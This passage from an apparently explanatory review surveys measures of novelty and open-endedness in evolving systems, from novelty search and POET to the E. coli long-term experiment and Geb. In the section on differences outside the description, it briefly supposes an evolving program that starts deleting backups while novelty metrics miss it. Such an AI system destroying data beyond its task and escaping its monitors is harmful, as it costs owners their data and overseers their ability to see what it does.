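where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The algorithm first describes each behaviour as a list of numbers, so that it can calculate distances. If the score exceeds a threshold, the new behaviour joins the archive.

Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 7 metres from its three nearest predecessors scores 4 and enters the archive, while one that stops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away scores 0.2 and does not.

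Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. They described each robot's behaviour by the position where it stopped. In the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in only three, because populations got stuck in the dead ends.

If a maze robot's behavior is described only by where it stops, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as identical. A robot that learned to drive backwards would get a novelty score close to zero if it stopped in a familiar corner. The researchers then tried other descriptions of behavior in the same maze.

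| Description of behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Position at up to 200 moments | no significant change |
| Final square on a grid | little change, except on the two coarsest grids |
| Final distance from the goal | solved in only 11 of 40 runs |

A four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 behaviours, still led to solutions, though it took about three times as many trials. A coarse grid merges neighbouring positions but keeps distant ones apart. If behaviour is measured by distance from the goal instead, positions in opposite parts of the maze count as the same when they are equally far from it, so a useful new position can look like an old dead end.

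A description can also register too much. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. Robots could now earn high scores by stopping at yet another point in the empty space outside, which required no skill at getting through a maze. (Selection for closeness did no better, with two.)

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tried to measure novelty without choosing the description by hand. The POET algorithm generates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. The original version described each course by a few features, such as roughness, stump height and gap width, so a new kind of obstacle could count as new only if it changed those numbers.

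Enhanced POET describes a course by how all the walkers, past and present, rank on it. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps. To compare two courses, the algorithm converts each ranking into evenly spaced values from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Walker | Flat course | Course with stumps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
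| C | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance between these courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the walkers rank in the same order on two courses, the distance is zero, however different the courses look. The method does not require information about obstacles, but it detects only differences that change the ranking of the walkers the run has produced so far. On the original kind of course, it took about 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made description to reach the same diversity.

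Researchers can also divide the space of descriptions into boxes and count how many a search has filled. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* splits each of seven measurements into five ranges, which gives 78,125 boxes. Its search filled 576 of them, while random sampling filled 205. In larger simulated worlds, the coarsest measurements were almost the same in every run, but total evolutionary activity and video file size grew with the size of the world. A large world could therefore look novel compared with a small one merely because it was larger.

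Novelty scores depend as much on the archive as on how behaviour is described. In a bounded space, scores must eventually fall as the archive fills up, even if every newcomer differs from all its predecessors. Discarding old entries keeps the archive small, and novelty search still solved the maze in all 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the latest 250 entries. But a behaviour that has dropped out of the archive can count as new when it returns. This did not harm the search, but it would inflate a measurement of the novelty a run produced.

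### Prediction error

Random noise scores highly whether novelty is measured by counts or by distances. Hughes and colleagues exclude noise by defining novelty in terms of an observer's predictions. The observer, a person or a program, examines the artefacts up to time t and predicts the artefact at a later time T. The expected error of this prediction is E[ℓ(t, T)].

The system is **novel** to this observer if

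for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, there is always an artefact further ahead that is harder to predict. The system is **learnable** if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a given observer if the artefacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Artefacts are learnable if an observer who has seen more of them predicts the same future artefact better. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses this definition in an argument about safety.

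The table shows errors that meet both conditions. They follow the formula 1 − t/T.

| Artefacts seen | Error on artefact 4 | Error on artefact 5 | Error on artefact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Errors increase along each row (novelty) and decrease down each column (learnability). Both patterns continue indefinitely with this formula, yet no error reaches 1. The definition sets no minimum rate of increase, so a system qualifies even if its artefacts become harder to predict by ever smaller amounts.

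A television showing static is not novel by this test. Once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, there is nothing more to learn. Static next year is no harder to predict than static tomorrow, so the observer's prediction errors stay level however far ahead it predicts. Counting new types would instead classify the static as novel, because nearly every frame would be a new type.

If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel with its own pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels do not help predict the next one. The prediction errors do not decrease down the columns, so the system is not learnable.

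A system fails on novelty if it stops producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Observers kept seeing new abilities at first, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month.

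Observers may disagree about whether a system is open-ended. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and its successive strategies can serve as the artefacts. An oracle that already knew perfect play would not consider AlphaZero open-ended, because none of the strategies would be novel to it. An average player would find the early strategies novel but would eventually be unable to learn from such unusual play, and so would not consider AlphaZero open-ended either. An expert who could still learn from each new strategy might consider it open-ended for longer.

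Once someone has fixed the observer and the rule for scoring errors, the verdict is a matter of fact, so disagreement does not make the definition arbitrary. But the verdict depends heavily on those choices. An observer who predicts only a program's speed will never be surprised by what else the program does. Hughes and colleagues require the scoring rule to be fixed without knowledge of the system, but this does not ensure that it covers the features that turn out to matter.

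The conditions are also hard to check. They cover every future time, so no finite run can confirm them, and a single prediction error that fails to fall violates the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which such failures only have to be unlikely, and another that replaces prediction error with the length of the observer's compressed description of the artefact. In either version, an experimenter needs a frozen copy of the observer from each moment to fill in the rows of the table.

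A simpler score combines surprise and learning in one number. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) rewards an image generator according to how much a second model, the Appraiser, improves by learning from its output:

reward = Appraiser's error before learning − Appraiser's error after learning.

If the error on an image falls from 8 to 3, the reward is 5. If the error stays at 8 for static and at 1 for a familiar image, the reward for both is 0. The reward depends on how quickly this Appraiser learns, so it would be small for an image that needs longer study.

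Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They propose to measure the information an agent needs for a given level of reward. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of action A is at least ρ,

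where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and I(θ; A) is the information about them that the choice of action carries. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time. With only 1,024 possible actions this cannot happen, because ten bits are enough to specify any of them. The definition excludes useless novelty, but Zhu and Van Roy developed it only for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. It also gives no credit for anything the reward leaves out.

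### Distance in a pretrained model

Researchers can use a pretrained model as the observer instead of training one. Such a model can convert an image or a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and things that people consider similar tend to get similar lists. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, a system that uses this property to search for interesting simulations. ASAL relies mainly on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

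ASAL takes pictures of a simulation at intervals and embeds each one. For each picture it finds the most similar earlier picture, and then it averages these similarities:

score = average over T of [ highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture ].

A lower score means more novelty. If the closest earlier matches for three pictures have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. A simulation that had frozen would score 1.

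Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata, which are grids of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The best known, Conway's Game of Life, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging but a weak check, because about 13,000 automata rank that high. The researchers also measured how fast the embedding changed in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. The speed levelled off exactly when the simulation appeared to become static.

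A related search for varied simulations was repeated with a model trained only on images in place of CLIP, and then with raw pixels. Both models led to variety that looked more meaningful to people than pixels did, and CLIP seemed slightly better than the image-only model, though the comparison was qualitative. Whatever the model, a score based on pictures cannot detect a change that leaves the picture the same.

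Systems that evolve programs or text now use embeddings to assess novelty. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) embeds the code of each new program and compares it with existing programs. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. This catches near-copies, but a program that does the same thing as an existing one with different code can fall below the threshold and skip the judge. *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, sends every candidate to a judge together with its nearest neighbours in the archive. A candidate that the judge considers novel enters the archive without a comparison of quality.

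*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked such scores against human opinion. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning tasks on how much each differed from earlier attempts in the same run. The table shows how closely various automatic scores matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with people |
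|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.54 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Embedding distance to the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| Share of concepts not used before | 0.51 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a graph of similar ones | −0.33 |

The best judge did better than the best distance, though their margins of error overlap slightly. The score in the last row used the same embeddings as the other distances but tended to rank attempts in the opposite order to people. Anyone who adopts an embedding score therefore has to test it on examples that people have rated, even if its formula is plausible. Bhushan and colleagues note that distance alone may not distinguish a new method from a difference in surface form.

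### Environments created and solved

An artefact can be new and understandable but still of no use. Wang and colleagues devised a count for POET that also requires success, called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. When it appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far.
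2. The system eventually solves it.

The system would not be posing new challenges if existing agents could already solve everything it invented. The second condition prevents the system from getting credit for impossible challenges.

In the 2020 experiments, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, as the researchers expected from its limited set of obstacles. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attributed the slowdown to harder courses, which took longer to solve. They expected the curve to flatten eventually because their walker could physically cross only a limited number of courses.

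ANNECS does not measure how different a new environment is, so it could keep rising on a series of ever higher stumps as long as the walkers kept improving. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) therefore adds a third condition, that a pretrained model must classify the task as interesting compared with those already solved. This count rose for as long as the researchers had the resources to run the system. Both counts lag because they include an environment only after an agent has solved it.

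### Differences outside the description

Suppose an evolving program that sorts files also begins to delete old backups. If the archive describes programs only by speed and accuracy, the new program is close to its parent and its novelty score is almost zero. An observer who predicts only test results has no reason to be surprised. The deletion may take only one line of code, so the embeddings of the two programs may be nearly identical. Counting distinct source codes detects the change, but it counts renaming a variable as equally novel.

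Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection applies here, since nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. Recording everything the program does would not help, because irrelevant details such as the exact timing of each step would make almost every run look new.

*TerraLingua* (2026) aims to measure novelty without listing the relevant features in advance. It simulates a world in which language-model agents leave texts for one another, and a separate language model rates each new text from 0 to 5 for novelty against all earlier ones. For example, the first bulletin board may score high and later ones lower. The rating model can respond to kinds of novelty that nobody named beforehand, but only if they appear in the texts and records it receives and it can recognise them.

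## Telling bounded from unbounded growth in a finite run

"Bounded" and "unbounded" describe growth over infinite time, so no amount of data from a finite run can settle which one applies. A system may stop setting records after a year of daily ones, or start again after a year without any. Researchers who call growth bounded or unbounded are therefore extrapolating, and their conclusion depends partly on the extrapolation rule they choose.

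### A steady pace or no ceiling

Bedau and colleagues stated their rule exactly in an appendix to the 1998 paper that introduced the three classes. Let M(t) be the highest value a statistic has reached by time t. The statistic is unbounded if

lim M(t)/t > 0 as t → ∞.

This limit is above zero only if the record keeps growing at least in proportion to time. If the limit is 0.1, for example, the record after a long time t is close to 0.1t, so doubling the length of the run roughly doubles the record. If growth is slower than linear, the ratio tends to zero even if the record grows without bound.

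The appendix similarly defines new activity as "positive" if its average over the whole run stays above zero in the limit. Suppose a system produces equal bursts of new adaptations at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The bursts never end, but the first million steps contain only seven of them. The average falls towards zero, so the system's new activity is not positive by this definition.

The rule is especially strict for mean activity. A component's counter rises by at most one per step, so the mean can grow at most linearly with time. Mean activity therefore counts as unbounded only if the average age of the components stays a roughly fixed share of the run's age. If the average age is 100,000 steps after a million steps, it must be about 200,000 after two million.

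Dolson and colleagues call the 1998 definition excellent in theory but point out that nobody can take the limit of a set of data. They add that most researchers seem to have judged by eye whether a graph was levelling off, which can be misleading. They recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and classifying the statistic by the limit of the best-fitting one. The statistic counts as unbounded if that curve eventually exceeds any given number, however slowly it grows.

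The two rules can give opposite answers. The table applies them to four curves that all pass through 10 at time 100.

| Curve | Value at 100 | Value at 10,000 | Value at 1,000,000 | 1998 rule | MODES rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1t | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Square root, √t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | bounded | unbounded |
| Logarithmic, 5 log₁₀ t | 10 | 20 | 30 | bounded | unbounded |
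| Saturating, 20t/(t + 100) | 10 | 19.8 | 20.0 | bounded | bounded |

The linear curve divided by time is always 0.1. The square root divided by time falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, and the logarithm divided by time falls even faster, so the 1998 rule groups both with the saturating curve. The MODES rule groups the square root and the logarithm with the linear curve because neither has a ceiling.

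The 1998 verdict also depends on the unit of time. Suppose a run gains five new types of program each time the total number of programs produced grows tenfold, and that total doubles every day. Each doubling adds about 1.5 types, so the number of types grows linearly, by about 1.5 a day. The run is therefore bounded when time is measured in programs produced and unbounded when it is measured in days. The MODES rule gives the same answer both ways, but it puts a run that needs ten times as long for every five new types in the same category as one that never slows down. Anyone who reports unbounded growth therefore needs to give its rate as well.

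### What a good fit can rule out

A good curve fit can rule out a ceiling close to the values a run has already reached, but not one a hundred times higher. Suppose a statistic follows the linear curve in the table and reaches 1,000 when the run ends at time 10,000. The saturating curve 100,000t/(t + 1,000,000) has a ceiling of 100,000, but it starts with almost the same slope and reaches 990 at time 10,000. If the measurements are accurate only to one or two per cent, they can't distinguish the two curves.

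The best-fitting curve is only the best of those the researcher tried. If the researcher compares one curve with a ceiling to one without, they may conclude that growth is unbounded only because they chose a curve with a ceiling that fits the data poorly.

### Fifty thousand generations of *E. coli*

The most thorough attempt to separate bounded from unbounded growth comes from Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment. Each day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later grow evolved bacteria in the same flask as their ancestor. They calculate fitness by dividing the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the ancestor's.

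In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the results from 50,000 generations. With w for fitness and t for generations, the fitted curves were

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The hyperbola can never exceed 1.7007, but the power law has no ceiling. Their values are close for most of the experiment.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
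| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 20,000 | 1.574 | 1.555 |
| 30,000 | 1.611 | 1.615 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |

Between 10,000 and 40,000 generations, the hyperbola and the power law differ by no more than about two per cent. Both fitted the data well, though the power law fitted better. Wiser and colleagues therefore also fitted each curve to only the early data, for example the first 20,000 generations, and used it to predict the rest. The hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement, while the power law predicted the later results accurately. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to all the data, because the later measurements did not influence the curve.

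In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) extended the test to 60,000 generations with more than 1,100 new competitions. This time they used a strain from generation 40,000 as the opponent, because small differences are easier to measure between evenly matched competitors. Across nine populations, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent.

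The new data clearly don't fit this hyperbola. They also exceed the power law's prediction, by a margin that is barely statistically significant. Both curves predict that gains shrink over time, but the populations gained slightly more in the last 10,000 generations than in the 10,000 before (2.7 against 2.4 per cent), though the difference is well within the noise. A ceiling much higher than 1.7 remains possible, since neither study tested every curve with a ceiling.

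Growth under the power law is extremely slow. By the fitted formula, fitness reaches 2 after about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years of daily transfers, and reaches 3 after about 20 million generations, or 8,500 years. Because its exponent is less than 1, the curve divided by time tends to zero. The 1998 rule would therefore call it bounded, although it is the standard example of growth without a visible ceiling. (Bedau and colleagues wrote the rule for diversity and activity, and did not apply it to fitness.)

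### The same data with other models and other measures

A curve can fit the data without showing why growth is slowing, and the reason affects what happens next. In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Good and Desai (2014) simulated populations under several models of how mutations affect fitness and compared the results with the average of six *E. coli* populations. In one model, each mutation has the same effect whatever others are present, and growth slows only because the population uses up a finite supply of useful mutations, which implies a ceiling. In others, useful mutations help less as fitness rises. The fitness curve alone was little help in distinguishing the models.

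A second measurement, the number of mutations the populations had accumulated, helped Good and Desai much more. Nearly two-thirds of the gain in fitness came in the first 5,000 generations, but about half of the mutations came after generation 10,000, and most of the 60 or so found by generation 40,000 were probably beneficial. Together, the fitness and mutation records ruled out many of the models but were consistent with an early burst in which returns diminish, followed by a long period in which beneficial mutations keep arriving with the same range of effects.

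If that account is correct, fitness on the logarithmic scale used by Good and Desai now rises linearly and would be unbounded under both rules. The measurements after generation 40,000 show no visible slowdown, which is consistent with this, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. The same experiment can therefore be bounded under both rules, unbounded under both, or bounded under one and unbounded under the other, depending on the model.

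Whether growth looks bounded can also depend on how researchers define the quantity they measure. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two definitions of fitness, both based on the growth of the evolved strain and its ancestor in the same flask. One is the ratio of the two amounts of growth, and the other is the difference between them. Suppose competitions at three points in an experiment give these results.

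| Doublings of evolved strain | Doublings of ancestor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 |

The ratio can keep rising after the difference has stopped rising if the evolved strain comes to need more food for each new cell, which leaves less for both competitors. Fink and Manhart simulated such a case and found that fitness levelled off early by one definition and kept increasing by the other.

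For the real *E. coli* data, the power law fit slightly better than the hyperbola under both definitions, so the original conclusion held. When Fink and Manhart scored the curves against the individual measurements, the power law explained 70.1 per cent of the variation and the hyperbola 68.2 per cent. The original study had reported much closer fits because it scored the curves against averages across the populations, which removes most of the scatter. So even after 50,000 generations in twelve populations, the power law's successful predictions are stronger evidence against a ceiling than its closeness of fit.

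### Ceilings that rise with the size of the world

Diversity is bounded in every simulation because a computer can hold only a finite number of components. Channon points out that it is also bounded in nature, since the number of atoms is finite. Ackley's concept of indefinite scalability avoids this problem because it concerns growth with system size as well as over time. A system is indefinitely scalable if raising its physical limits, such as memory or population size, always raises the maximum diversity it can reach.

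To test whether a system's ceiling rises with its limits, a researcher runs it until growth stops, records the ceiling, raises the limits and starts again. Larger worlds usually need longer runs, so stopping every run after the same length of time could make a scalable system look stuck. Because nobody can continue these tests forever, Channon recommends that researchers state how large a system they tried and how long they ran it.

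Channon applied the test to Geb in 2019, and by 2024 Geb was still the only system anyone had evaluated this way. Channon measured an agent's complexity by counting the distinct genes involved in building its neural network. The largest world was 80 squares on each side and could hold up to 6,400 agents, each with up to 160 neurons. Maximum complexity kept rising as the limits on world size and neuron count rose, but only logarithmically. Each time both the world's side length and the neuron limit doubled, the most complex agents gained about 1.9 genes.

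Channon illustrates how slow this is by imagining a world a million times as long, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents of at least 160 million neurons each. A millionfold increase is only about 20 doublings, which add some 37 genes. The most complex agent would have about 53 active genes, while a nematode worm has about 20,000. (The published calculation enters 8 million in the formula, although the imagined world is 80 million squares long. Entering 80 million gives 59 genes.)

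Reaching 20,000 genes at this rate would take more than 10,000 doublings. Fewer than 270 doublings, starting from one atom, would exceed the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Geb passes the test for indefinite scalability as far as anyone has taken it, but in practice its complexity would remain tiny. Channon regards finding a system whose complexity grows faster with size as a grand challenge for the field. For instance, if the ceiling rose with the square root of the world's length, the same millionfold increase in length would raise the ceiling by a factor of 1,000.

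### Repetition and undecidability

There are two further mathematical limits on conclusions about the long run. The first is that an isolated, finite, deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. The longest it can go without doing so is called the Poincaré recurrence time. Adams and colleagues use this limit to define unbounded evolution. Under their definition, part of a larger system counts as unbounded only if it goes longer than the recurrence time without repeating.

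A system with six states and two possible rules illustrates the definition. Under either rule alone, the system soon settles into one or two states if it starts in state 3. If something outside keeps switching the rule, the system can instead go through states 3, 5, 6, 4 and 1 and then repeat the last four forever. Neither rule alone could produce that history, so it counts as innovative. But it is not unbounded, because it repeats every four steps, which is less than the recurrence time of six.

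Adams and colleagues then tried three ways of letting the rules change in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. Rules that responded to the system's own state produced open-ended behaviour most reliably, and only they kept producing it as the systems became larger.

Recurrence rarely matters in a real run. A simulation with one megabyte of memory, including the state of its random number generator, has about 10^2,400,000 possible states. It could run for the lifetime of the universe without coming close to visiting them all. When a simulation stalls after a few thousand generations, the cause is something else, such as a shortage of useful mutations within reach.

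The other limit is undecidability. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. For any program, one can build a simulated world that gains one new component at every step while the program is running and none after it stops. Growth in this world is unbounded exactly when the program never stops. A general method for telling bounded from unbounded growth would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

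Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved that if a program can always decide whether a system has adapted to its environment, there is a strict limit on how steadily the system's complexity can grow. Systems that meet their strong definition of open-endedness must therefore be undecidable, and finding the complex states of those systems is undecidable too. They measured complexity using sophistication and related measures that give random strings a low score.

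These theorems apply to systems with unlimited memory and show that no single method works for all of them. Researchers can still settle particular cases, such as the York report's example of bit strings that keep getting longer. The theorems also don't explain why the *E. coli* data are hard to interpret, since noise and limited time would cause the same difficulty even if every question about growth were decidable.

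*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called omega. A random Boolean network is a set of switches that each turn on or off depending on the states of a few others. With fixed rules, the network always ends up in a single state or a repeating cycle, and its starting state may determine which one. Omega combines the lengths of the cycles found, giving more weight to those where the network spends more time. It is zero if the network always ends in the same cycle and increases with the number and persistence of different cycles.

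Omega is easy to compare between small networks, and López-Díaz and colleagues used it to test mechanisms such as mutating rules and switching between contexts. But a researcher can recognise a cycle only by watching it repeat, and a large evolving population may never return to an earlier state during a run. A high score also reflects a varied set of repeating patterns rather than unbounded growth.

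### Runs that change class

All the rules above assume that a run has one class of long-term behaviour, which enough data would reveal. If a system can change class, however, no fixed length of time is long enough to determine its long-term behaviour.

In 2023, Borg and colleagues argued in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that such changes deserve study in their own right. They use "evolved open-endedness" for open-endedness that a system acquires through its own evolution, with human culture as an example. Early humans made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. Someone who fitted a curve to the first half of that record would have found a plateau, with no hint of what came later.

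The *E. coli* experiment contains a smaller example. The medium has always included citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food under these conditions. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on it. No curve fitted to that population's earlier fitness could have predicted this. The new ability also made the standard fitness test unsuitable, so Lenski and colleagues left the population out of their analysis, and the curves for later generations describe only populations that had not evolved to grow on citrate.

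Growth that follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve looks exponential at first. When it reaches one per cent of its ceiling, it is only about one per cent below a true exponential, a gap that few measurements could detect. Early acceleration therefore gives almost no information about whether a ceiling exists or how high it is.

Researchers can sometimes use knowledge of the system to judge whether growth is bounded when the curve alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues expected Enhanced POET's nearly straight curve to flatten eventually because their walker has physical limits. Conversely, a flat curve is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling if the system can change its own rules or gain access to a new resource.

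Early data can still provide a lower limit on any ceiling to growth. A researcher can fit saturating curves with higher and higher ceilings and find the lowest ceiling that the measurements don't rule out. The result might be that growth has continued for 30 days and that any ceiling is at least three times the present level. The researcher can then predict the next ten days and check the prediction. If it fails, either the curve was wrong from the start or the system has changed, and either way the earlier estimate of the ceiling no longer holds.

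## Systems that pass the tests, and whether they should

Researchers have checked these tests by trying to build systems that deserve to pass and by trying to pass with systems that nobody would call open-ended. According to Channon, Geb was the only self-contained artificial system that had met every condition for unbounded activity by 2024. Pichler's computational ecosystem had shown unbounded total activity, but only before any correction for chance. The same was true of some runs of the Tree of Life Simulation, which de Pinho and Sinapayen tested in 2026.

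### How Geb works

Geb's agents live on a 20-by-20 grid that wraps around at the edges, with at most one agent per square. An agent can mate with or kill the agent in front of it, turn left or right, or move forward. There is no food, and the experimenter sets no score. Channon designed Geb this way so that all selection would come from what agents do to one another.

Each agent's neural network controls its actions and takes its inputs from the outputs of nearby agents' networks, so activity in one agent can set off activity in its neighbours. Every run starts with a full grid of agents, each with a single 0 as its genome. Mating joins part of one parent's genome to part of the other's and flips one bit. The join is always off by one position, so genomes can grow or shrink.

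The genome contains rules for growing a network, rather than a list of its connections. Growth starts from three neurons, each labelled with a string of 0s and 1s. Each rule applies to neurons whose labels begin with a certain string, and it replaces a neuron with up to two others and sets the links between them. If one rule covers labels beginning with 01 and another covers 011, the more specific rule applies to a neuron labelled 0110. Evolution can therefore add exceptions to a rule that already works.

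Whole genomes were unsuitable as components because so many mutations in them had no effect. Channon first counted whole rules, but these had a similar problem, since changing the label that a rule produces often makes no difference to the network. Channon then settled on the beginning of the label that a rule applies to, together with the rule's link settings. A component counted as present only if some agent used the rule to build its network.

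### Three rounds of testing

Channon first classified Geb as unbounded in 2001, after 20 runs with the original kind of shadow. The typical run in the paper lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births, enough to replace a full population about 1.5 million times. Total and mean activity rose quickly in Geb and much more slowly in the shadow. New activity stayed positive in Geb, while the shadow showed only occasional blips. Geb fell into class 3b because its diversity was bounded, which was unavoidable in such a small world. But Channon wrote that the results "cannot be considered conclusive", because the shadow could drift away from the real run and one permanent component could inflate the mean.

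In 2003 Channon repeated the test with a resetting shadow and component-by-component subtraction, and Geb passed again. The 2006 account describes a second set of 20 runs. In a typical run of about eight million steps, total, mean and median activity all kept growing after the correction, and new activity stayed positive. Channon concluded only that there is reason to believe Geb's evolution is unbounded, because a revised test must be tried on many systems before anyone can be certain of its results.

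Some runs did not show this pattern. In the first set, two populations almost died out, and one was taken over by agents that only turned and tried to kill. In the second set, three populations almost died out and two stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time, and expects them to disappear in larger worlds. At the original size, however, the failures limit what "unbounded" can mean. If a quarter of the remaining runs failed every eight million steps, fewer than three in 100 would survive for 100 million steps.

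### What evolved in Geb

Channon could explain only the early stages. For roughly the first ten to twenty thousand steps, agents followed crude strategies such as always moving forward and killing. Then, in every run to that date, a species took over whose members turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill. Their networks responded to one another's outputs, so neighbours kept each other spinning, and an attacker needed exact timing to hit one. "Rebels" appeared later, which turned to face the spinning agents and attacked them. The rebel Channon analysed took its inputs from the signals the spinning agents used to stimulate one another.

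Most rebels had networks too complicated to understand in detail. The numbers of agents mating and killing kept shifting, which suggested that new species were appearing, but Channon could say only that they resembled earlier species and were different. The 2006 paper calls this a significant weakness, since in practice it becomes impossible to identify new behaviours in Geb, let alone understand them. The statistics indicate that new adaptations kept appearing for millions of steps, but people can describe only the first few adaptations.

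This makes it hard to rule out a less interesting explanation, that much of the new activity came from interchangeable components, which do the same job in the network. Channon noticed in 2001 that these became more common as a run went on. One might replace another without changing behaviour, yet each could persist long enough to count as new. Channon argues that such replacements cannot produce unbounded growth by themselves, because a component's activity no longer counts once it drops out of use. But Dolson and colleagues' objection to the median applies here, since a permanent majority of components could keep the median rising while interchangeable variants among the rest supplied the new activity. Many components in Geb did persist for most of a run. Channon reasonably compares them to the genes that humans share with flies and plants, but the statistics would look much the same in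 a population that had stopped changing its behaviour.

Channon now recommends looking at what has evolved as well as at the numbers, because this could increase confidence in the test or expose a flaw in it. A system that passes and whose later behaviours people can understand would be a major advance. *Biomaker CA* (2023), which presents a simulated world of plant-like organisms, objects that, whether or not Geb is really open-ended, its environment is so simple that it is hard to see how to extend it to more interesting ones.

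### Maley's toy models

Claims of unbounded activity in artificial systems predate Geb. In 1999 Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, described four deliberately simple models, called Urmodels. Each runs on a 256 by 256 grid, where a square can hold one species with a 32-bit genotype. The whole genotype is the component. A run starts near the centre and stops before the grid is full, because Maley thought life on Earth was still far from its limits and should be compared with systems that are still growing.

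| Urmodel | What decides who spreads | Diversity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing: species copy themselves into empty squares | unbounded | same as shadow | same as shadow |
| 2 | being different from competing neighbours | unbounded | unbounded | falls towards zero |
| 3 | matching the fixed bit pattern of a square | unbounded | unbounded | rises, but below shadow |
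| 4 | matching patterns that evolve to avoid a match | unbounded | bounded, below shadow | positive, above shadow |

Urmodel 1 shows how little it takes to make diversity grow. At each step, every species copies itself into all adjacent empty squares, and every copy has a mutation. After *t* steps the occupied area is a diamond of 2*t*² + 2*t* + 1 squares, or 221 after 10 steps and 20,201 after 100. Most of this growth comes from the geometry of empty space, and it would continue as long as there was space. It involves no selection, so Maley added selection as a requirement.

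In Urmodel 3, each square represents a host with a fixed pattern of 32 bits, and the evolving species are parasites. A parasite can displace a neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. Maley declared this the first artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. He considered Urmodel 4, in which the hosts also evolve, another example.

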